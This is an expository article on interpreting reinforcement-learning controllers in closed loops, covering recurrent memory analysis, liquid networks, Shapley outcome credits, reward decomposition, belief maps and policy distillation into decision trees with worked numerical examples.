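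λ = average of ln[ δ(t+1) / δ(t) ]

A negative value means the difference shrinks. For the crosswind car, the value would be −0.69 in its loop and 0 for the policy alone. The values were consistently negative for the trained policies and positive for random networks, across three types of recurrent network and two training methods.

Li and colleagues address the objection that the resets impose the repetition, and that any stable network will repeat itself if its inputs do. They feed the network a recorded sequence of observations over and over until its hidden state settles into a cycle. They keep the cycle only if its actions would produce those same observations, as the real loop requires. They found such self-consistent cycles in trained networks but not in random ones.

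Certain directions in the hidden state correlated strongly with the shape of the agent's route. When Li and colleagues set those directions to the right values and everything else to random values, the agent settled on the best route in around 50 steps instead of around 250. Randomising only those directions removed the advantage. This is good evidence that the agent uses this part of its memory to choose its route, because the researchers changed the memory and observed how the agent then behaved in the loop. However, all the tasks had resets, and Li and colleagues have not tested whether similar structure appears in continuous control, such as motorway driving.

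### Small networks built for inspection

A different approach is to make the controller small from the start. Many of these networks use neurons that change continuously in time. The standard equation for such a neuron network is

τ dh/dt = −h + φ( W h + m y )

Here y is the input, W and m are weights and φ is a curve that limits the output. Each neuron moves towards a target value, and the time constant τ determines how fast. With τ = 1 second, the neuron covers about 10 per cent of the distance to the target in a tenth of a second, and with τ = 0.1 seconds it covers about 63 per cent.

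In a *liquid network*, the time constant depends on the input and on the state of the neurons, so the same neuron can react quickly in one situation and slowly in another. *Neural circuit policies*, which date from 2020, connect a small number of liquid neurons sparsely, in a pattern inspired by the nervous system of a worm. A later version, the closed-form continuous-time network or CfC, avoids the differential equation. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, write its update as

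h(t) = σ(F) ⊙ G + [ 1 − σ(F) ] ⊙ H

F, G and H are small networks that receive the previous hidden state and the current input. G and H each output a candidate for every neuron's new value, and σ(F), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how the two candidates are mixed.

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) tested nine kinds of recurrent network, each with 19 neurons, on keeping a car in its lane. An image-processing network extracted features from the camera picture, and the 19 neurons turned them into a steering angle. The networks learned from recordings of a human driver and then drove in a simulator, in summer and winter scenery.

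With so few neurons, one can plot each neuron's activity along a 1-kilometre drive and compare it with the bends in the road. Two of the networks have neurons whose resistance and capacitance both vary with the input. These networks had average correlations of about 0.65 in summer, and 0.69 and 0.77 in winter. Six of the other seven were between 0.38 and 0.48 in summer and between 0.32 and 0.53 in winter. Farsang and Grosu describe the advantage over the other models as more than 1.5-fold, but the seventh had correlations of 0.67 in summer and 0.66 in winter.

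These correlations are weaker evidence of readability than they seem. Farsang and Grosu calculated them between each neuron and the network's own steering output, reasoning that the steering follows the road. But steering must follow the road in any car that stays in its lane, whatever happens inside the controller, which is the behavioural illusion again. A high correlation shows that a neuron is active when the car steers, but not what the neuron responds to or whether the car would steer differently without it.

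Farsang and Grosu also added noise to the camera images and found that the saliency maps of the doubly liquid networks changed least. Stability is convenient for a reader, but it doesn't show that a map reflects the network, since a map unrelated to the network could be just as stable.

### Do liquid networks learn causes?

Supporters of liquid networks claim more for them than readability. Tumma and colleagues cite 2021 work by Vorbach and colleagues for the claim that these networks learn "provably causal" representations. If this is true, a liquid network would steer by the road itself rather than by something that merely appeared alongside it in the training data, and an explanation of the network's behaviour could rely on that.

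A network trained to imitate the crosswind log could learn either the real policy or its memoryless rival and make no errors. Recordings alone cannot distinguish the two, so which one the network learned would depend on its design and training. A liquid network might learn the real policy more often, but testing this requires letting the network drive.

In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (2022), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues study this difference between learning from recordings and acting in a loop, which they call the open-loop to closed-loop causality gap. They found that, with proper training, all the image-processing designs they compared did equally well in conditions like those in the training data, although earlier results had suggested that some designs handle the gap much better than others. In unfamiliar conditions, the size of the network mattered most, whatever its design.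 They published the paper in 2024 as *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels*.

The study compared ways of processing images, not types of memory, so it does not refute the claim about liquid networks. But it suggests a simpler explanation for why one design may drive better than another, which is better training. Its results also favour large networks, which are the hardest to inspect.

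Tumma and colleagues tested memory directly by training several kinds of recurrent network to imitate an expert at the Atari game Seaquest, then letting the networks play the normal game and five altered versions. CfCs did best in the altered versions, which supports the claim that they are robust. However, the best CfCs had dense, low-rank (mathematically simple) connections. Very sparse wiring, the distinctive feature of neural circuit policies, did not make them as robust. In the normal game, LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network, did about as well as CfCs overall and much better than CfCs when the wiring was very sparse.

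Tumma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how long the networks remember. They found that CfCs forgot faster than LSTMs, and they argue that this helps in games where the right move depends on the last few frames, because a network with a long memory can pick up coincidences from the distant past. This explanation does not depend on knowledge of causes, and it would not apply to every task. For example, if the crosswind car forgets 10 per cent of its remembered correction at each step, so that u(t) = 0.9 u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t), it settles a sixth of a unit away from the middle of its lane.

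### Identical networks trained in and out of the loop

All the lane-keeping and Seaquest networks above learned from recordings. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, examined what this does to a recurrent network as it learns. They took two identical networks of 100 neurons with the same initial weights. The task was to push a weight along a line until it came to rest at a target:

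position(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t)

velocity(t+1) = velocity(t) + u(t)

Both networks receive the weight's position but not its velocity, so they have to work out the velocity from memory. One network learned by controlling the weight in episodes of 50 steps. The other learned to imitate a network that had already mastered the task, using random inputs that its own outputs could not affect. Ger and Barak tested both by letting them control the weight.

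To describe the networks in readable terms, they fitted a simple rule to each one's behaviour at many points during training:

u ≈ −k₁ position − k₂ velocity

If a controller followed this rule exactly, the eigenvalues of the loop would be the solutions of

λ² − (2 − k₂) λ + (1 − k₂ + k₁) = 0

The product of the two eigenvalues is 1 − k₂ + k₁. For the weight to settle, both eigenvalues must have a size below 1. Their product must then also have a size below 1, so k₂ must be larger than k₁. A controller that responds only to the position cannot bring the weight to rest.

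The network in the loop learned in three stages. It first learned to push against the weight's position, which quickly reduced its errors but made the weight swing with growing amplitude. Its errors then barely fell for a long time while its recurrent connections developed an estimate of the velocity. This stage ended when the eigenvalues of the whole loop fell below 1 in magnitude and the weight began to settle. In the last stage, the network learned to reach the target quickly and without swinging.

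The imitating network improved at first too, but then its error in the loop rose to a sharp peak before falling again. Over training, its imitation error fell by only about a factor of ten, while its error in the loop fell by about a factor of 10,000. At the peak, its outputs were already close to those of the network it was imitating, yet it controlled the weight badly. Both networks ended up with similar values of k₁ and k₂.

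Ger and Barak trace the long second stage to a conflict between controlling the weight well now and keeping the loop stable later. In a simplified linear version of the first stage, the eigenvalues are 1 ± √s, where s measures how the network's output responds to its input and is slightly negative. If s is −0.04, the swings grow by about 2 per cent per step. They grow by a factor of 2.7 over a training episode of 50 steps, but by about 18,000 over 500 steps. The imitating network's training did not penalise this growth.

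The network's recurrent weights are still close to zero in the first stage, so an analysis of the network alone would find eigenvalues near 0 and a memory that fades almost immediately. It would give no sign that the loop is unstable. The crosswind car shows the opposite mismatch, with a policy that never forgets inside a loop that settles quickly. Ger and Barak therefore combine the environment and the network in one system:

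next environment state = A × environment state + B zᵀ h

next hidden state = m C A × environment state + W h

A and B describe how the weight moves, C selects the position, and m, W and z are the network's input, recurrent and output weights. The learning stages were visible in the eigenvalues of this combined system but not in those of W alone.

The theory assumes a linear network and a linear environment, but the effect also appeared in the experiment's two networks, which were nonlinear. Ger and Barak also trained networks to follow a moving target with a cursor. Those trained in the loop again improved in steps, learning slow movements before fast ones, while the error of those trained outside it again rose to a peak before falling.

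A description of a controller's memory that closely reproduces the network's outputs on recorded inputs has passed the same kind of test as the imitating network did at its peak. To find out whether the description captures what keeps the weight at the target, one has to let the controller it describes move the weight.

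## Attributing the outcome of a run, not just the action

Running a controller shows how well it performs, but not which observations it needed. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and a lamp shows which one. An agent that always opens the door the lamp shows will always get the prize. How much of this success is due to the lamp?

Beechey and colleagues list several earlier studies that applied the Shapley formula to the agent's value function, its estimate of future return. That estimate is 1 whether the lamp shows left or right. An onlooker who couldn't see the lamp would also predict 1, because the agent can see it, so the lamp gets a credit of 0. But if the agent couldn't see the lamp, it would open the correct door only half the time, and its average return would fall to 0.5. Measured by that drop, the lamp's credit should be 0.5.

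Both numbers are correct. The 0 measures how much the lamp helps an onlooker forecast the return, and the 0.5 measures how much it helps the agent earn that return.

### Three payoffs for the same formula

Beechey and colleagues call their framework Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, or SVERL. It uses the Shapley formula with three different payoffs v(C), where C is the set of features that are known. To explain behaviour, v(C) is the probability of the chosen action. To explain a prediction, it is the average value estimate over the states that match the current one on the features in C. To explain an outcome, it is the return the agent would earn if it had to act on C alone:

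π_C(a | s) = average of π(a | s′) over the states s′ that match s on C

v(C) = expected return from s if the agent follows π_C in s and π in every other state

The average weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Computing the first two payoffs takes only queries to a network and a record of which states occur. Computing the third requires rerunning the policy, because withholding a feature can change the action, which can change the rest of the run.

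The rule for π_C is an assumption about what the agent would do with less information. Beechey and colleagues chose it because it stays closest on average to the original action probabilities among all policies that use only the features in C. They considered retraining the agent without the missing features, but the new policy would solve a different problem. They also considered feeding the network a special value for "unknown", but a network trained without this value would not have learned to treat it as missing information.

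The lamp's credit depends on what we assume the agent does when it can't see the lamp. If the agent always opened the left door, the lamp's credit would be 0 whenever the prize was on the left and 1 whenever it was on the right.

Small changes to the prizes separate the three kinds of credit. In the last two rows, the prize is worth 1 when it is on the left and 3 when it is on the right.

| Prizes | Credit for the action | Credit for the value estimate | Credit for the outcome |
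|---|---|---|---|
| 1 behind the door shown | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 behind both doors | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 3, lamp shows left | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 3, lamp shows right | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |

In the third row, seeing the lamp lowers the forecast from 2 to 1 because it reveals that the prize is the small one, but it still helps the agent find that prize.

The same patterns appear in less artificial tasks. In one of the grids in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the agent should go north from every square. The expected return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. In a lower square, the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the value estimate, because knowing it lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. Its credit for the outcome is 0, because the agent would go north even without knowing it.

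The reverse happens in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every value estimate is 0 and every square gets a credit of 0 for that estimate. The outcome credits are highest for the opponent's two marks in a line that the agent has to block.

Knowing why an agent chose the best action isn't enough to work out how much each feature contributed to the outcome either. In another grid, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, but the two contributed equally to the return. The horizontal coordinate also made the worst move more likely.

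### Credit for information

An outcome credit measures what observing a feature is worth to the agent. Suppose ice adds ten minutes to a car's journey, but the car would take the same route at the same speed whether or not it detected the ice. The ice sensor's reading then gets an outcome credit of 0, although the ice made the car late. *BXRL* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can be deeply embedded in the environment's dynamics and still get no credit if it doesn't affect the agent's decisions. To measure the delay caused by the ice itself, one would have to rerun the journey on a dry road.

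Outcome credits can also go to information that the agent never uses. Suppose a second lamp always agrees with the first, and the agent looks only at the first. If we withhold the first lamp and keep the second, the rule for π_C averages over states in which the second lamp shows the same thing. The agent opened the correct door in all of them, so the return stays at 1. Either lamp alone appears sufficient, and each gets a credit of 0.25, even though disconnecting the second lamp would make no difference to the real agent.

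Something similar happens to the car that Beechey and colleagues describe as following the directions on road signs but ignoring the distances. At its second junction, a correct turn gives a return of 9 and a random one gives 4 on average. Their standard calculation splits the difference equally, giving 2.5 each to the direction and the distance, because the car's actual route contains only one junction with each combination.

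Filling in the missing feature from its overall distribution instead gives the unused lamp 0 and the other lamp the full 0.5. Beechey and colleagues generally avoid this convention because it would also include cases where the lamps disagree, which never happens. For someone deciding which sensor to repair, though, crediting a sensor the policy ignores is a serious error, and the method can make it even when it takes full account of the loop.

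### Withholding a feature once or throughout the run

Suppose the agent must now pass through ten pairs of doors in a row, each with its own lamp. A wrong door ends the run, and the prize of 1 is behind the last correct door. Withholding the lamp at the first pair halves the return, so that lamp gets a credit of 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 at each later pair, so the ten credits add up to 5, although the prize is only 1. Shapley values divide the return among the features of one state, so one can't add them up over a run.

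If we withhold the lamps everywhere, the agent gets through with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Together, the lamps therefore add 0.999 to the probability of getting through.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* calls these the local and global versions. The local version suits questions about one decision, and the global version suits questions such as which sensor a car depends on most. The two can give very different answers in a system that corrects its own errors. The crosswind car could lose its first reading with almost no lasting effect, but it would never steer if it had no readings at all.

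In one small grid, the global credits were 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one. The vertical coordinate had a negative local credit in one square, where knowing it alone made the agent more likely to take a wrong step.

Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's credits for actions or predictions always average exactly 0 over all states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, so this average can't serve as a global explanation. The credits for predictions cancel because a value estimate is above average in some states and below it in others, as with the −1 and +1 in the table of prizes. Outcome credits don't have to cancel in this way.

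### What the calculation costs

With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets C, and each needs an average over the states. Beechey and colleagues use a version of Minesweeper with only 16 squares, but this gives 65,536 sets, and the game has about 175,000 states. They describe it as near the limit of exact calculation.

Outcomes take the most computation to explain because each combination of a state and a set C of features defines a different policy, whose return one must estimate. Even a game with 8 features and 53 states has 13,568 combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train three networks that share computation across all the combinations.

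The first network receives states with some features hidden and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It can't recover them exactly, so it learns their average, which is π_C. The second network learns the return of an agent that uses π_C in the state e that we want to explain and follows the original policy elsewhere. It minimises

[ r + γ V(s′ | e, C) − V(s | e, C) ]²

where r is the reward for moving from s to s′. The third network outputs the credits φ(i) for a state, and learns to make them add up correctly for every set C:

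[ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i) ]², where the sum covers the features in C

Any remaining difference between the sum of all the credits and the total is then shared equally among the features.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values in the 53-state game, a simple version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three networks, which means a typical error of less than 0.1 in a game where each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1. Errors in the first network made the later networks less accurate.

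Beechey and Şimşek also trained networks to explain actions in versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training settled reliably after roughly a million updates. However, there are no exact values to compare the results with at this size, and they stress that a low training error doesn't measure accuracy, because the last network learns to explain the approximations of the one before it. The experiments didn't cover outcomes, so they give little indication of how accurate outcome credits would be for a system as complex as a car.

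In a further test on explanations of actions, Beechey and Şimşek replaced the first network with a single randomly drawn state that matched the known features. This halved the total training time and avoided the first network's errors. In another test, they trained the explanation networks while the agent was still learning. When they updated these networks only once or twice per policy update, the errors rose sharply whenever the agent suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 updates the errors stayed relatively low.

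The second network learns its returns from experience, so the approximate outcome credits also depend on a forecast. They can be checked in a simulator by rerunning the policy with the feature withheld and recording the return. Some more recent methods don't address outcomes. *ReShap* (2026), for example, is designed for policies with many inputs and actions, but it uses the policy's output as the payoff.

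### Interpreting the credits

A credit doesn't show why a feature affected the outcome, and people readily supply a reason. In Minesweeper, unopened squares with mines under them got negative outcome credits. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They tested this by calculating each square's credit for the probability of opening that square. These credits were positive, as they had expected.

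A mistake in the earlier paper shows why such checks are necessary. For a taxi collecting a passenger, the paper reported that the vertical coordinate mattered much more than the horizontal one. It explained that a taxi knowing only its column might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place, which carries a large penalty. The later paper reports that the two coordinates had accidentally been swapped. The explanation sounded convincing because it described a real effect, but it considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

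Beechey and Şimşek say formal user studies are still needed to find out whether SVERL's explanations help people. There is more evidence from users about methods that describe a policy's expected outcomes.

### Splitting the forecast by type of reward

A method can describe where an agent is heading by forecasting the result or by reporting what happens, and the difference matters. Suppose an electrician rewires the lamp overnight so that it now shows the empty door. The agent still follows the lamp and estimates a return of 1, but it earns 0. The lamp's credit for the value estimate stays at 0, but its credit for the outcome falls from 0.5 to −0.5 because the agent would now do better by guessing.

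*Reward decomposition* divides an agent's forecast into types of reward. As Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the designer splits the reward into meaningful parts before training, and the estimated return Q splits in the same way:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the types of reward. For example, a car might compare two actions like this:

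| Type of reward | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 4 | 6 |
| Collisions | −1 | −5 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

A bar chart of these numbers shows that the car brakes because it predicts that swerving would be dangerous, even though swerving would save time. If the car picks the action with the highest total, the chart faithfully shows how the car compared its options.

The estimates in the chart may still be wrong. A car that has never driven on ice might estimate almost no collision penalty for swerving, and so swerve. The chart would correctly show why the car swerved, but not that it would skid. Many agents have a separate policy network that chooses the actions, and use value estimates only to train it. For these agents, the chart describes the network that evaluates actions, not necessarily the one that selects them.

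*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 non-experts, who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Only participants who had both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher on understanding the agent than those who had neither.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found a clearer benefit for reward bars. Participants saw summaries of an agent's behaviour, with or without the bars, and judged which types of reward the agent valued more. The bars improved their answers in both environments tested. This is good evidence that people can read an agent's preferences from the bars, which display them almost directly, but it doesn't show that people could tell when a forecast was wrong.

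### Recording which future the agent expects

Reward bars show what kind of reward the agent expects but not the events that lead to it. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that one can't generally recover these events from a trained value function. In the paper's example, an agent can take either of two routes, each with a return of 2, so the value estimate for the starting point is 2 whichever route the agent expects to follow.

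They therefore record the expected events during training. A standard method called Q-learning updates its estimate after each step from s to s′ like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate and a* is the action with the highest estimate in s′. Yau and colleagues add a second table H, the *belief map*, and update it in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

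The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, so H(s, a) counts the discounted future visits to each state and action. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying each expected number of visits by its reward and summing gives exactly Q(s, a) at every stage of training. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, which start with random weights, but Yau and colleagues found that the method still worked well with them.

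The belief map matches the agent's estimate, including any errors in it. After the electrician's visit, the map would still show the agent reaching the prize, while a simulation would show the agent opening the empty door.

Yau and colleagues found such a mismatch in blackjack. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded games. The second agent's belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, which led it to stop drawing too early. Simulating its future games would have shown that it stopped early, but not the false expectation that caused this. A mismatch can also come from differences between training and use, or from systematic biases in the learning method.

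They checked the mathematical relation between H and Q numerically and did their own interpretation of the maps. This work supports the claim that the maps are faithful to the value estimates, but it didn't test whether users understand the maps.

### Forecasts for each step

A belief map adds up visits over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 may mean that the agent will certainly reach a state in two steps, or that it has an 81 per cent chance of being there now. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, keep the steps separate. For any outcome o that a user cares about, such as a reward or a collision, they estimate

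O_h(s, a) = expected value of o after h steps, if the agent takes action a in s and then follows its policy

If o is 1 when a collision happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of a collision at step h. The discounted sum of these numbers gives back the usual estimate:

Q_o(s, a) = O_0 + γ O_1 + γ² O_2 + …

The method learns O_h for one state from O_(h−1) for the next state, so it doesn't need a model of the environment. It can also learn from actions that the policy wouldn't choose. A user can then compare the forecasts for braking and swerving step by step.

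An explanation has to stop after some number of steps H. If the outcome at each step lies between −1 and 1, the part left out is at most γ^H / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, this bound is about 0.05. With γ = 0.99 it is about 60, out of a possible total of 100, and reducing it to 1 would take about 460 steps.

Averages can also describe a future that never happens. If a car passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, its expected position is in the middle of the obstacle. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise an earlier method for showing only the most likely course of events, which could leave out half of what the car does, but that method would at least show a route the car might take. Treating "passes on the left" and "passes on the right" as separate outcomes avoids the problem here, if the user thinks to do this in advance.

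O_h is defined as what really happens under the policy, but in practice it is an estimate whose accuracy depends on where the data came from. If we trained it on runs after the electrician's visit, it would show that the agent gets no prize, even though the agent's own value estimate was still 1. If we trained it on earlier runs, it would make the same error as the agent. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) uses a similar method but builds the forecast into the agent's own value estimator, which predicts each of the next N rewards separately, so it explains what the agent expects.

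### Choosing which scenes to watch

The most direct way to find out what an agent does is to watch it, but a run may last for hours. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects short video clips of the moments when the agent's choice matters most by its own estimate:

importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

A state's importance is high when one action leads to safety and another to disaster, and 0 when every action is equally good.

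HIGHLIGHTS shows clips of real events but selects them using the agent's value estimates, which are forecasts. After the electrician's visit, the agent would still estimate 1 for the door shown and 0 for the other, so HIGHLIGHTS would select this moment and show the agent opening the door to an empty room. The summary is most likely to leave out dangers that the value estimates don't reflect. For example, the car that has no information about ice might estimate the same return for braking and for driving on. The importance would then be 0, and the clip of the skid might never appear.

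According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training could correctly judge which performed better, and the clips worked better for this than other summaries. The paper argues that scenes shouldn't be selected only for large differences in value, and adds other criteria.

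Watching an agent does not seem to be enough to judge what it is trying to achieve. In the 2022 study of reward bars, people in a motorway-driving task did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS clips and bars than with the clips alone. Across both environments, HIGHLIGHTS clips with bars had no overall advantage over another kind of summary with bars, although they seemed to help in the driving task when the agent's preferences differed only slightly.

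## Replacing a policy with a simpler one that people can read

Clips and forecasts show how a policy behaves in particular situations. An engineer who wants a description of the whole policy can instead read a surrogate, which is a simpler policy trained to imitate the original. Researchers call this training *distillation*, the original policy the teacher, and the surrogate the student. The student is often a decision tree, which chooses an action by a series of yes-or-no tests, but it can also be a list of if-then rules or a short program. The finite-state machines that Koul and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks are also surrogates.

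The surrogate has to act like the teacher if it only explains the teacher's driving, but if it takes over driving the car, it only has to drive well.

### Two students with the same error

The simplest way to distil a policy is *behavioural cloning*, which means recording the teacher's runs and training the student to predict each action from what the teacher had observed and remembered. The usual test is how closely the student predicts the actions in a part of the recording held back from training.

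Suppose the teacher is the crosswind car's policy, u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t), and we have a log of 100 steps. One student has learned to repeat the last correction, and another to steer twice as strongly as the teacher.

| Policy | Average error on the log | Offsets in steps 1 to 4 when it drives |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| u(t) = u(t−1) | 0.01 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| u(t) = u(t−1) − y(t) | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

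On the log, each student is wrong by half the current offset at every step, one to the right and the other to the left. The offsets add up to 2, so each student's errors add up to 1, an average of 0.01 per step. When the students drive, the copying student never steers, while the other reaches the middle of the lane sooner than the teacher.

The copying student looks accurate on the log because each of its predictions starts from a correction the teacher made. Repeating a correction of −0.999 is almost exactly right, but a policy that only repeats corrections would never have reached −0.999 on its own.

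### How far one wrong action can spread

Suppose a student picks the teacher's action in 99 per cent of the stored states. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through a run of 100 steps without a wrong action is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so 63 per cent of runs contain at least one deviation. The figure depends heavily on independence. In 100 runs of 100 steps, the student makes about 100 errors. If there is one in every run, no run is free of deviations, and if they all fall in the same run, 99 runs are.

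Until the student first acts differently from the teacher, it visits the same states the teacher would under the same disturbances. Their agreement on stored states therefore helps predict when the student will first deviate, but not what happens afterwards, when it may be in a state the teacher never visited.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a worst-case bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, let J be a policy's expected total cost over T steps, and let ε be the student's error rate on the teacher's states. Then

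J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T² ε

One factor of T appears because the student has T chances to make an error, and the other because each error can spoil up to T steps. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 100. No run of 100 steps can cost more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

Large losses of this kind do occur. In an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues describe, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it, with an error rate of ε when the previous item is correct. If the program has to use its own last prediction instead, the expected number of mistakes is

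T/2 − [ 1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1) ] / (4ε) + 1/2

For the same T and ε, this is about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 when someone supplies the correct items.

Ross and colleagues also prove a more useful bound, in which ε is the error rate on the states that the student itself reaches:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + u T ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterwards. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 1 if u is 1, and at most 5 if u is 5. If one error can ruin the rest of the run, u is about 100 and the bound is no better than the earlier one.

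The crosswind car recovers easily. If it is in the middle of its lane and makes one correction that is wrong by 0.5, its offset is 0.5 in the next step, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, which adds up to 1. On a mountain road without a barrier, the same error could send the car over the edge.

### Letting the student drive

To get a low error rate on the student's own states, one has to train it on them. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

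1. Run the teacher, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train a student on this record.
3. Run the student, and record the states it reaches.
4. Find out what the teacher would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the record.
5. Train a new student on the whole record, and return to step 3.

The procedure runs for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the student that performed best in validation. The teacher can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor student doesn't fill the collected data with irrelevant states.

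In the crosswind example, the copying student would spend its whole run at an offset of 1 with a remembered correction of 0. The teacher would output −0.5 every time, so the student's average error on its own states would be 0.5, fifty times its error on the log. The next student couldn't fit these new examples by copying.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the student was a linear formula that converted pixels into a steering angle. Behavioural cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and had little information about recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the player trained by behavioural cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further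 away and so never showed how to get free.

A neural network is a convenient teacher because it can label any number of situations, whereas a person would have to label thousands of unfamiliar ones. But training still involves running the partly trained student policies, which usually requires a simulator.

DAgger guarantees that the amount by which the student falls short of the teacher grows only in proportion to T, if three conditions hold. One wrong action must not do too much harm, the training loss must be strongly convex, and at least one possible student must imitate the teacher well on all the states collected. Decision trees don't meet the second condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and they may not meet the third either. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if a tree can't approximate the teacher well, the extracted policy performs poorly, and proposes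 training a tree policy directly instead.

DAgger also can't help a student that lacks information the teacher uses. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations. Such robots often receive only the last one or two camera images and carry out up to a second of planned movements before they look again. In a furniture-assembly task, switching to a demonstrator that didn't rely on memory affected the best interval between looks much more than reducing compounding errors with a variant of DAgger did. This is evidence against the usual explanation for why looking less often works, which is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Once the robots received enough past images, those that looked at every step did best. A tree that receives only the current observation also lacks information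 its teacher uses if that teacher is a recurrent network.

### Weighting errors by what they cost

DAgger in its basic form treats every wrong action as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the example of a corridor to show why this can select the wrong student. Suppose the task lasts 99 steps, a prize worth 99 lies behind a side exit near the left end, and a prize worth slightly less lies at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the side exit. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the exit, which gives it 99 per cent agreement, but it walks past the exit and earns nothing. A student that always walks right has only 1 per cent agreement but earns more than 98.

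The return that a student loses compared with its teacher is exactly

Σ over all steps of the average of [ V(s) − Q(s, student's action) ]

where the average covers the states that the student reaches. V(s) is the teacher's expected return from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a and the teacher acts from then on. In the corridor, the student that always walks left loses everything in the one step past the exit.

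Bastani and colleagues therefore add a weight to DAgger:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

Their method, VIPER, draws training examples from the record with a probability proportional to this weight and fits a decision tree to them. If the teacher always takes the action it rates highest, the weight is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. The tree is then most accurate where a mistake would do the most harm, and less reliable elsewhere. The weights also contain any errors in the teacher's estimates, so VIPER, like HIGHLIGHTS, can miss a danger that those estimates don't reflect.

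The weighting makes trees much smaller. In Pong, VIPER matched its teacher's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, whereas basic DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The teacher network received screen images, but the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and the paddle's speed. Readers can therefore learn from the tree when the paddle moves up, but not how the network gets the ball's position from the pixels, or whether it does.

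### Small enough to verify, small enough to read

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees mainly so that software could prove properties of them. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, they distilled a neural network into a tree of 31 nodes, which played perfectly in 50 test games. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. Adding a node to the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed the problem, and the program then proved that the tree never loses.

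In a footnote to the same paper, Bastani and colleagues say that the network didn't have this flaw, and add that they couldn't tell whether it had others. The proof therefore helps someone who uses the tree as the controller, but it gives no assurance about the network. The flaw would have misled anyone who read the tree to learn about the network's weaknesses.

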